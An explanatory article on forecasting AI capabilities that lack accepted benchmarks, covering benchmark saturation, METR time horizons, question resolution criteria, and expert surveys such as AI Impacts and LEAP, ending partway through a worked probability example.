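# Forecasting AI capabilities that have no established benchmark yet

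## What does it mean to forecast an ability that has no test?

AI capability forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, and when. Governments use these estimates to plan laws and spending, and AI companies use them to decide how soon they will need stronger safeguards. Forecasting is easiest when there is already a good benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare AI systems. If the best system solved 40% of the tasks last year and 60% this year, a forecaster can make a reasonable guess at next year's score, then check it against the actual result a year later.

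Several of the abilities people most want to forecast have no benchmark that experts accept. No standard test shows whether an AI system can pick a research question worth a year's work, change a voter's mind, or run a project for a month without supervision. People forecast these abilities anyway, often without knowing how anyone would later check the forecasts.

### Abilities and scores

An ability is different from a score, even when both go by the same name. Psychologists call the ability a construct. For example, "knowledge of medicine" is a construct, and 86% on a medical exam is a score meant to reflect it.

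A benchmark score can quickly stop reflecting the ability it is meant to measure. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, illustrate this with the history of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Its makers introduced it in 2020 as a hard test of expert knowledge. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored about 43% that year, against roughly 90% for human experts. By 2023 its successor GPT-4 had reached 86.4%. Later models scored in the high 80s, where the exam could barely distinguish between them, a condition known as saturation. Some of the gains may also not have come from knowledge. When researchers hid one of the answer options, GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57% of the time, which raised the suspicion that its training data had included the questions.

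A clean score has a further weakness that matters for trend lines. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmarks can rank AI systems but cannot show how much better one is than another. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but a rise of five points on a benchmark may be a trivial gain at one end of the scale and an enormous one at the other. In an example from the paper, a system that makes scientific breakthroughs on even a small share of its attempts would change the world, and further increases in its success rate would matter much less. So even where benchmark scores show which system is better, they may not give a clear answer to whether AI progress is speeding up.

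### How far the tests reach

A forecaster's difficulties depend on what is missing. There may be no measure of the ability, several weak measures that each capture part of it, or a sound measure that stops short of the level that matters. Research taste roughly fits the first case, persuasion the second, and long-horizon autonomy the third.

Research taste is skill at choosing which research questions and experiments are worth pursuing and at judging their results. An AI system with this skill could direct research as well as carry it out, including research on better AI. Of the three abilities, research taste is the closest to having no measure at the end of 2026. It can take years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, and good researchers disagree in the meantime.

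Some rough stand-ins have begun to appear. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new evaluations by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks that call for judgement. In one, AI models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to grade, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet METR also rated newer models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at this task, where a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar". These verdicts are hard to reconcile, and they evidently depend heavily on where the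 judges set the bar, unlike scores from a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

Persuasion, the ability to change what people believe or do, has several weak measures. An experimenter can ask people how strongly they agree with a claim, have them discuss it with a chatbot, then ask again and score the change in their answers. But these are questionnaire answers from volunteers who agreed to pay attention, and the change may not last a month or affect how anyone votes. An experimenter can also ask readers which of two arguments they find more convincing, but a system could do well on one of these measures and poorly on the other.

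Long-horizon autonomy is the ability to finish a long piece of work without human help. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced a well-known measure of it, the time horizon. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the system can manage, not how long the system runs.

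This measure is limited by the length and kind of tasks it uses. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR then had. METR added much longer tasks that November, but the projects people worry about last for weeks or months. METR's tasks are also self-contained and mostly in software, and a program can check most of the answers. Real projects involve other people, background knowledge and changing goals, and METR reports that AI systems did worse on messier tasks.

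### Three ways to forecast without a test

The most direct method is to ask people. Forecasting researchers call this elicitation: collecting probability judgements by a set procedure. A probability forecast puts a number on a belief, such as a 70% chance that some event will happen by the end of 2030. If the event then fails to happen, the forecaster was not necessarily wrong, since 70% leaves room for that. The check comes from many forecasts together. Of all the events to which a forecaster gives 70%, about seven in ten should happen, and a forecaster whose numbers hold up in this way is well calibrated. (Formulas exist for turning such a record into a single grade.)

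A large 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, is a typical example. Respondents estimated when machines would be able to outperform humans at every task, and the median estimate put a 50% chance on this by 2047. The median is the middle answer, with half the group expecting an earlier date and half a later one, so a few wild guesses barely move it. A similar survey a year earlier had produced a median of 2060. Elicitation is convenient because respondents don't need a benchmark to answer, but without one nobody can be sure they had the same thing in mind. When respondents to the 2023 survey were asked about the full automation of labour instead, the median was 2116. Some of this 69-year gap is reasonable, because automating all labour also requires employers to adopt the machines, but the gap is still large for a change of question.

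Some projects put their questions to superforecasters, people with a top record in large forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions such as elections and wars. Their skill may not carry over to AI. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, a 2023 essay on the website of the forecaster Nuño Sempere, points out that people improve at forecasting by making predictions, checking them and adjusting, and that questions about the distant future allow very few such rounds. Tournaments over short periods may also teach the wrong habits. For example, assuming that things will change more slowly than you think is useful for predicting next year's events but may be a bad rule for AI over the next ten years. Short-term records can also reward ignoring rare events. If a worldwide catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, a forecaster who says 0% will probably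 have a slightly better record for decades than one who correctly says 2%.

Another approach is to extend the trend of a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the ability nobody can measure yet. Time horizons are one such proxy. A forecaster plots them against AI systems' release dates, fits a line, and reads off when it reaches a month of human work. The risk is that the proxy may not track the ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and where companies have focused their training. Progress on abilities that are harder to check may not have sped up at all.

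The time-horizon scale can also mislead. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for them than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for work inside the company.

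People also forecast from qualitative indicators, which are observable signs that count as evidence about an ability without giving it a score. One example is a change in how much of their own work AI researchers hand over to AI. Such signs can be closer to the ability itself than any benchmark, but they are hard to interpret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside evaluators with unusual access tried to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic had them redact was open to several plausible interpretations. The redactions also covered most of what METR had found most informative, so readers cannot easily weigh that evidence themselves.

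A forecast can also take the form of a scenario, a written account of one way events could unfold, step by step. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes how AI systems could take over AI research and soon surpass people. Such a scenario gives readers particular events to watch for, but a vivid story can easily seem more probable than it is.

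### Why not wait for the test?

One reason to make such forecasts is that companies have tied safety rules to abilities. Sarma and colleagues describe frameworks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind under which a specific dangerous ability triggers stricter precautions. Anthropic's policy treats the ability to do AI research autonomously as one such threshold. Sarma and colleagues also name persuasion, cybersecurity and biological research as fields where AI could become dangerous well before it matches human ability in general. Precautions take time to prepare, so a company that waits for a test to show that its AI has crossed a threshold has started too late. If no test exists, the company may not notice the crossing at all.

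The other reason is that tests are slow and expensive to build, while new AI systems arrive quickly. Between 17 November and 11 December 2025, four leading companies each released a major new model. METR's original time-horizon figures rested mostly on tasks that took people eight hours or less, as its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains, so it needed longer ones. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in late January, about ten months after the first version, enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The warning about figures above 16 hours came a little over three months later. Longer tasks arrived in November 2026, so for about half a year the best-known measure of autonomy could not be trusted at the top of its range.

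Measuring a time horizon requires timing skilled people on the same tasks, which takes more time and money as the tasks get longer. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates the cost of doing this for 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. With two people attempting every task, it would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks. The problem is worse for research taste, because the equivalent of a 32-hour task might be a research programme.

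### The missing track record

Unlike weather forecasters, who learn the next day whether it rained, forecasters of advanced AI mostly don't find out whether they were right. Sarma and colleagues make this their central complaint in a review about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define primarily as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. AGI by this definition has not arrived, so nobody has a record of correctly predicting when it would. In an older analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which the review cites, experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had already failed.

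Single teams or individuals produced most of the influential mathematical models of AI progress, and independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or check the code for errors. There is also no data on whether to give more weight to AI researchers, who know the technology but have no special training in forecasting, or to superforecasters, who are skilled forecasters but lack the technical expertise. Someone who forecasts well on narrow questions, such as whether an AI system will score above 90% on MMLU by a given date, may not do so on broad ones. The review therefore gives its lowest robustness rating to specific arrival dates and its highest to trends in computing power and investment, which are inputs to AI rather than abilities.

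Language models drafted most of the review's text, and its human authors then checked and revised it. The literature search was not systematic, so the review is better as a guide to the field than as a count of the work in it. But the argument about validation does not depend on how many papers the authors read, since no forecast can be checked against an event that has not happened.

The argument is weaker for narrower abilities. Most definitions treat AGI as something that arrives once, but persuasion, research taste and autonomy improve gradually. A forecaster can sometimes identify a part of one of these abilities that an observer could check within a year or two. Whether that part still represents the ability people care about depends largely on how the forecaster words the question.

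## How is a vague ability turned into a question with an answer?

"Will AI have good research taste by 2030?" is too vague to use as a forecasting question, because two people could agree on everything that happens before 2030 and still disagree about the answer. It needs an operationalisation, which is a definition precise enough for an observer to say whether an AI system has met it. It also needs a resolution criterion, which is the written rule for deciding the answer.

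Even simple events need careful definition. In *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, the forecasting company FutureSearch points out that the robotaxi company Waymo "expands to London" could refer to a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these may come months apart. The essay *types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat or another cultured animal product for under $100. It was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling something regularly, and an arbiter had to settle the bet.

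### Writing the question

Under a useful test from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments gave superforecasters their name, a question is too vague if a clairvoyant who could see the whole future still couldn't answer it. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, for people who submit questions to that forecasting website, include an AI example that does poorly on this test: "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?"

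The first step is to define the ability narrowly. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the group behind *AI 2027*, divides research taste into setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. An AI system could be good at one of these and bad at another. Selecting experiments is probably the easiest to observe, so suppose the question is about that.

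The next step is to list what would count as having the ability. An AI system that selects experiments well should choose ones that teach researchers more than a professional's choices would, for the same computing budget. The list should also cover near misses, such as whether it counts if the system proposes a thousand experiments and a person picks the best five. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) made such a list for coding in *Timelines Forecast*. They started from AI systems that do very well on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and listed what those systems might still be unable to do at a real company, such as finishing a project from a vague description without ready-made tests to show whether the code works.

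The writer then needs an event that someone could observe, such as a contest between an AI system and professional researchers, and a date by which it must happen. The question also needs someone to judge the outcome. Metaculus warns against criteria that depend on a person or group saying particular words, because people under pressure often choose vague ones. The answer to a question about when an AI company will announce "human-level research taste" would therefore depend partly on how the company words its announcements.

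Finally, the writer needs a fallback in case the named source disappears. The choice depends on whether the question is about a fact or about something the source itself does. If NASA stops publishing temperatures, a forecaster can still use another agency's figures to check whether a year was the hottest on record. But nobody else's declaration can replace the World Health Organization's if the question is when it will declare a pandemic over.

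### A forecaster reads the fine print

A small clause in a question can decide the answer, so good forecasters look for such clauses first. In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland analyzes two questions from LEAP, the institute's panel of AI experts and superforecasters.

One question was about the share of American ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars would provide in 2027 and 2030. "Self-driving" meant Level 4 or above on a scale kept by the engineering body SAE, so Mayland checked whether SAE was likely to redefine Level 4 before then. He also checked the starting figure, 0.27% of trips in late 2024. That figure covered only Waymo, which is open about its numbers, but the final answer would have to include companies such as Tesla that might not be. He considered how fast robotaxis would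 spread only after making these checks.

The other question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 or 2040. These are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. "Substantially help" is vague, so the question counted an AI's contribution only if five specialists would agree that it was original, important and unlikely to exist without the AI. The word "solve" mattered more. Mayland took it to mean that the Clay Institute had recognised the solution, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. To count by 2027, a solution had to appear by the end of 2025. He gave that a 2% chance. For 2030 he gave 40%, about twice the panel's median, and he suspected that the Clay rules had lowered the other forecasts.

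Suppose an AI system solved one of the seven problems and the solution was published in the middle of 2026. The two-year rule would stop it from counting until at least the middle of 2028. Mayland's 2% forecast would then score well because of the rule, even though AI had done the mathematics before the deadline. A forecaster who missed the rule and gave 2027 a high probability would get a worse score, despite being closer to the truth about AI. Mayland said that when a question is badly defined, you might get "100 people forecasting 100 different questions".

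### Four kinds of criterion

A landmark event is an achievement that outsiders can recognise, like the solution of a Millennium problem, but a question about one still needs careful wording. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) covers the same seven problems as LEAP's question, but requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. A proof by a mathematician with a great deal of AI help could count for LEAP's question but not for Metaculus'.

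In a blind contest, AI systems and human experts do the same task, and judges score the results without knowing who produced them. A program calculates the score on RE-Bench, so blinding is unnecessary there. Lifland and Jurkovic treated a score of 1.5, above about 95% of human attempts, as roughly the level of the best human. No program can score research taste this way, so people must judge it, and they may mark work up or down if they know an AI produced it.

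One way to settle a question about a vague ability is to let a panel of judges decide. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) does this for AGI, which counts as existing for its question once more than half of LEAP's panellists agree that it does. The definition they were given requires the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Nobody is likely to test every occupation, so the panellists will still have to use their judgement. Forecasters must therefore predict the panel's decision as well as the technology. Someone who expects AGI in 2035, and expects the panel to take three years to accept it, should answer 2038.

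The last kind is based on which an employer would keep if it had to choose between its staff and its AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use this choice in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* to define an Automated Coder as AI that the leading AI company would keep using for coding even if it had to give up its human software engineers to do so. A company with an Automated Coder could still keep its engineers, since the two together might do better than either alone. The AI Futures Project also has a more exact version, in which the company can spend 5% of its computing power on running the AI, and its coding must go as fast with no human coders as it would with human coders and no AI.

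*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes a Superhuman AI Researcher as arriving roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This is a higher bar because the AI has to compete with an ideal team, not the company's existing staff. In the 2025 model, the AI's research taste must match that of a team in which everyone is as skilled as the top researcher, on 1% of the company's computing power. The system must also be an Automated Coder.

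An employer's choice reflects everything the job requires, including skills nobody thought to list. But companies don't face this choice yet, so somebody has to ask managers what they would do or estimate their choice from outside the company.

### Four questions about research taste

Questions of each kind might read as follows:

- Landmark event: By 31 December 2029, will NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences, give a best-paper award to a paper whose authors state that an AI system chose the research question and the experiments? The award lists and the paper settle it. If one conference closes, the other two still count.
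- Blind contest: By 31 December 2029, will an AI system beat at least 15 of 20 professional AI researchers at choosing experiments? Everyone gets the same ten unsolved problems and the same computing budget. An outside team runs the chosen experiments, and five judges who don't know who chose them rate how much each result taught them. If nobody holds such a contest, the question is void.
- Panel's verdict: In January 2030, will at least 8 of 15 AI researchers agree that the best AI system chooses research directions as well as a typical researcher at a leading AI company? The question's author names the 15 in advance, with five reserves.
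- Employer's choice: On 31 December 2029, would the AI company with the most computing power rather have AI choose all its experiments, with no human input, than have the world's best researchers choose them with no AI? An outside evaluator asks the company's five most senior research managers in confidence, and the majority decides. If they refuse, the evaluator judges from public evidence.

| Question | Faithfulness to the ability | Ease of resolution | Delay | Openness to gaming |
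|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark event | Low: one lucky paper is enough | High: anyone can look it up | Up to a year, for peer review | High: a company can submit thousands of papers |
| Blind contest | Medium: leaves out the choice of long-term directions | Medium: clear result, but someone must pay for the contest | Months | Medium: developers can train AI for the format |
| Panel's verdict | Fairly high: panellists can weigh any evidence | Medium: easy to count votes, hard to check them | Weeks to vote, longer for opinions to catch up | Medium: companies control much of the evidence |
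| Employer's choice | High: covers whatever makes the choices useful | Low: the choice is hypothetical | Weeks, if the company cooperates | High: managers may gain from a flattering answer |

Questions that are easier to settle tend to measure the ability less directly. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call this the trade-off between rigour and relevance. A stranger can look up the answer to an easy question, and Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Research taste can't be looked up, so the question writer has to choose one of its consequences, which will also depend on other things. For example, the answer to the award question could be "no" because the conferences banned papers designed by AI, or because the authors didn't disclose the AI's role.

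Replacing "expand to London" with "carry a paying passenger in London" makes the question both easier to settle and closer to what most people want to know. The trade-off between these two goals starts only once the obvious ambiguities are gone. Precise numbers don't always make a question easier to settle. In 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic defined a "superhuman coder" as an AI system that would let a company, using 5% of its computing power, run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. Checking this would require access to the company's internal records, and AI could make every engineer redundant without reaching those numbers.

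### One question or several?

A forecaster can estimate how much the answer to a question would reveal about the ability. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that AI will have good research taste by 2030. You also think an AI-designed paper has an 80% chance of winning an award if AI has good research taste, and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Seeing the award should then raise your estimate from 30% to about 46%. If the chance of an award without good research taste were only 10%, seeing it would raise your estimate to about 77%. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way of finding informative questions about the risks of AI by asking experts to build networks of questions in which the answer to one changes the probability of another.

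No single question is likely to be good enough, so many forecasters recommend using several. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* mentions at least five operationalisations of "human-level AGI", and suggests that an index built from a few overlapping questions can capture a fuzzy concept better than any single question. However, using several questions takes more resources, and very similar questions are dull to forecast. Karger and colleagues want some questions that are easy to settle and others that are clearly relevant. They also want early warning signs that correlate strongly with the outcome but only weakly with each other. Sarma and colleagues add that standard wording would make forecasts easier to compare.

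The weak correlation matters because using several questions helps only if they go wrong for different reasons. Suppose each of five questions has a 70% chance of giving the right answer about an ability. The majority will be right about 84% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time if they all go wrong together, and in that case their agreement will make people too confident. The four research-taste questions could easily share a flaw, since all of them rely on what AI researchers consider good research. An AI system that had learned to imitate the field's current fashions might do well on all four.

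The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how methods can agree without being independent. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated when an Automated Coder would arrive in three ways, based on time horizons, on how much AI speeds up coding, and on revenue. The dates were similar, which they took as a "somewhat encouraging sign" that their forecasts were robust. Less than three months later, they calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI had already sped up progress there to about 1.7 times the historical rate. Even the most aggressive of their August models had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. METR's assessment relied heavily on judgement, so the true figure may be lower, and Lifland and colleagues could not say with confidence why their model had missed the speed-up. But the three methods differed only in how they set the level of progress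 needed for an Automated Coder, so their agreement couldn't have revealed a mistake in the rest of the model.

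## What can surveys and forecasting panels tell us?

Even a carefully worded question can get different answers depending on who answers it and how. The organisers of a survey or panel first decide whose opinions they want and invite those people. They then write the questions and, if they are careful, test them. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers, the group has test respondents think aloud as they answer, which shows how they interpret each question.

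Participants usually make their first estimates alone, because hearing someone else's number tends to pull people towards it. In some designs they then compare reasons and revise their estimates. The organisers combine the answers into one forecast, often by taking the median.

### Why take the median?

Suppose five people forecast a benchmark score as 30%, 40%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the actual score is 65%. The median, 50%, is closer to the actual score than three of the other four forecasts. If the actual score is above the median, every forecast below the median misses by more than the median does, and the reverse holds if the score is below. So on any question, the median does at least as well as about half the participants. To beat it over many questions, someone has to be in the more accurate half most of the time, and few people manage this if their errors are largely due to chance.

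The median is also less affected by extreme answers. In the large 2023 survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts asked some of them how many years it would take before there was a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the mean answer was about 784,000 years because a few people gave enormous numbers, while the median was 70 years.

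But the median can't correct an error that most of the group shares. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the "wisdom of the crowd" depends on independent and unbiased judgements. If nearly everyone expects too little progress in AI, the median still beats half the group, but the same people, who forecast faster progress, beat it on every question. Adding participants doesn't always help either. When Metaculus combined the forecasts of AI programs in a spring 2026 tournament, teams of two to ten top programs did better than the best program alone, but much larger teams did worse than the small ones.

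### Four ways of asking

The simplest design is a one-off survey. For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. This design covers many researchers cheaply, but the 15% who answered may have differed from the rest. Sarma and colleagues warn that researchers who are optimistic about the field may be overrepresented. To reduce such bias, AI Impacts paid respondents and kept the invitation vague. It also checked who had replied. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected advanced AI sooner, so a sample that was more representative on this trait would have given slightly earlier dates. AI Impacts could only check traits it could look up, not opinions.

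In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, participants answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, then answer again, over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for participants to change their minds and harder for a famous participant to dominate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a similar exercise about a trial that tested whether language models help novices do laboratory biology. After the forecasters learned the trial's results and saw one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk fell into a notably narrower range. Because they received both, it is hard to know how much of the agreement came from the trial's results and how much from following the group.

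The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters considered threats to humanity, including AI. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, which gave participants a reason to think hard about distant questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers, and the experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate on them overall. A tournament can reward accuracy only on questions that resolve while the reward still matters to participants, and most questions about advanced AI take longer than that to resolve.

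A standing panel questions the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether individuals have changed their minds. Separate surveys are poor at this. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a report on a 2019 survey, could compare the answers of only 49 people who had also answered the same version of the question in 2016. Their forecasts had moved to later dates, even though the two surveys gave similar results overall.

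### How wording changes the answers

The 2023 survey also tested the effect of question wording. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the same question. Some estimated how many years it would take for there to be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others estimated the chance of this happening within 10, 20 and 40 years.

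Researchers gave earlier forecasts when asked for a date than when asked for a probability, although a group with consistent beliefs should give the same forecast either way. When asked how long it would take for the probability to reach 50%, they gave a median answer of 20 years. When asked for the probability within 20 years, they gave a median answer of 30%, and the median reached 50% only at 40 years. Grace and colleagues then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which put the 50% point 17 years away for the date question and 34 years away for the probability question. In the 2019 survey, asking for dates produced timelines 57% shorter than asking for probabilities did. Nobody knows which question produces more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight.

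Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even bigger difference, moving the 50% point from 2047 to 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The gap also appeared in a similar survey from 2016, for which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported 45 years for tasks and 122 for occupations.

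Both questions told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, so the time employers would need to adopt the machines should not explain the gap, although some respondents may have ignored this instruction. Another possible explanation is that the occupations group first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles that people asked about "every task" did not consider. Also, only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues say they do not know which explanation is right.

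The estimate also depends on how the answers are combined. The 2047 figure is the year in which the average of the fitted curves reaches 50%, although Sarma and colleagues call it the median estimate. Adamczewski combined the tasks and occupations answers, used medians, and got 2073 from the same survey. He recommends instead reporting a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. Even this range doesn't show how much the researchers disagreed. For 2048, a quarter of them put the chance below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%.

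Surveys like this are therefore better at showing changes in opinion than at giving dates. The tasks forecast moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and the question's wording can't explain the move because it stayed the same. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. Researchers clearly changed their minds in the year that ChatGPT became famous, whether or not 2047 is a good estimate.

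### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started its panel, LEAP, in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues counted 339 experts who had completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and the panel awards prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

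The panel's members differ from the wider group of experts the institute invited. Of the experts who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has taken a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18% of those invited. When the institute gave more weight to the underrepresented groups, its main results barely changed. But weighting can't show how the company employees who didn't respond would have answered, and they are the people most likely to have seen unreleased AI systems.

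Each survey has five or six questions, on subjects such as AI's abilities, use, costs and effects on society. For a quantity, such as the share of American work hours that AI will assist in 2030, panellists give a middle estimate, a number they think the answer has a 25% chance of falling below, and one they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. This lets the institute separate disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty, both of which a single median would hide. Each source accounted for about half the variation in the experts' forecasts.

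The panel is also limited by the shortage of good tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the fourth survey, from late 2025, which was partly about whether AI could speed up its own development. There was no direct measure of this, so the institute used scores on a benchmark of hard programming problems as an indicator. The median expert expected a score of 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed.

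Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, repeated a question from the first survey about how important AI would be by 2040. Panellists answered on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who had completed both surveys. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Some participants changed their answers much more, with 15% going up by more than one level and 11% going down by more than one. Many superforecasters had earlier preferred "technology of the decade", but the group's most common first choice was now "technology of the century", the level of electricity.

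The median expert also gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because these dates assume that the panel does agree before 2100, an expert who held both median views would give a 40% chance by 2050 (50% of 80%) and would reach even odds some years later.

On another question, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts. They thought AI would be able to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the experts said 2030. In the panel's first surveys, superforecasters had generally expected slightly less progress than experts. Both groups may still have been too cautious. Their median forecasts for the longest software tasks AI could complete at that success rate by the end of 2026 were about three and a half hours, and METR reported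 a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed.

Some of the panel's questions, like the one about AGI, are about what panellists themselves will say in the future. *Introducing LEAP* presented one such result as a forecast of events, and the institute revised its account after critics pointed this out.

### Which test would settle the argument?

A large panel can show that people disagree about AI, but it may not show what would change their minds. In a pilot study in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters whether AI would make AI progress three times as fast, and how their answers would depend on future test results. All the experts had some experience forecasting AI, and five had a relevant advanced degree or experience in machine-learning research.

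The organisers defined "three times as fast" using effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train AI with improvements in the methods. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its methods need half as much power to reach the same performance, its effective compute is four times as large. More exactly, effective compute measures how much more computing power a team would have needed to match the new model with the old methods, given about three months to adapt them. Benchmarks can't compare very different models fairly, so the definition relies on an imaginary panel of experts to judge when two models are equally good.

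The question was whether effective compute would grow, in some two-year period before 2029, by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would mean a year's worth of progress at the 2018–2024 rate every four months. METR reports a median probability of 20% from the experts and 8% from the superforecasters.

The organisers then asked for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event assuming another has happened. Assuming AI did better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the median forecasts were 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. The gap between the groups shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. But both groups said they would learn little from AI beating people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, since many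 already expected this to happen by 2027.

The groups disagreed more under other conditions. Supposing a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the pilot's experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The groups also disagreed about the consequences. The organisers asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in one year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The superforecasters' median forecast was below 0.5% for each event, and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even when the groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were divided on this and expected physical limits and human intervention to slow its effects.

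METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete with people on month-long projects would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration. The figures support this only if AI succeeds. To see why, take a superforecaster with the median views, and suppose this person gives AI a 25% chance of passing the month-long test. The forecasts for passing and failing must average out to 8%, so the forecast for failing must be about 5%:

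0.25 × 18% + 0.75 × 4.7% ≈ 8%

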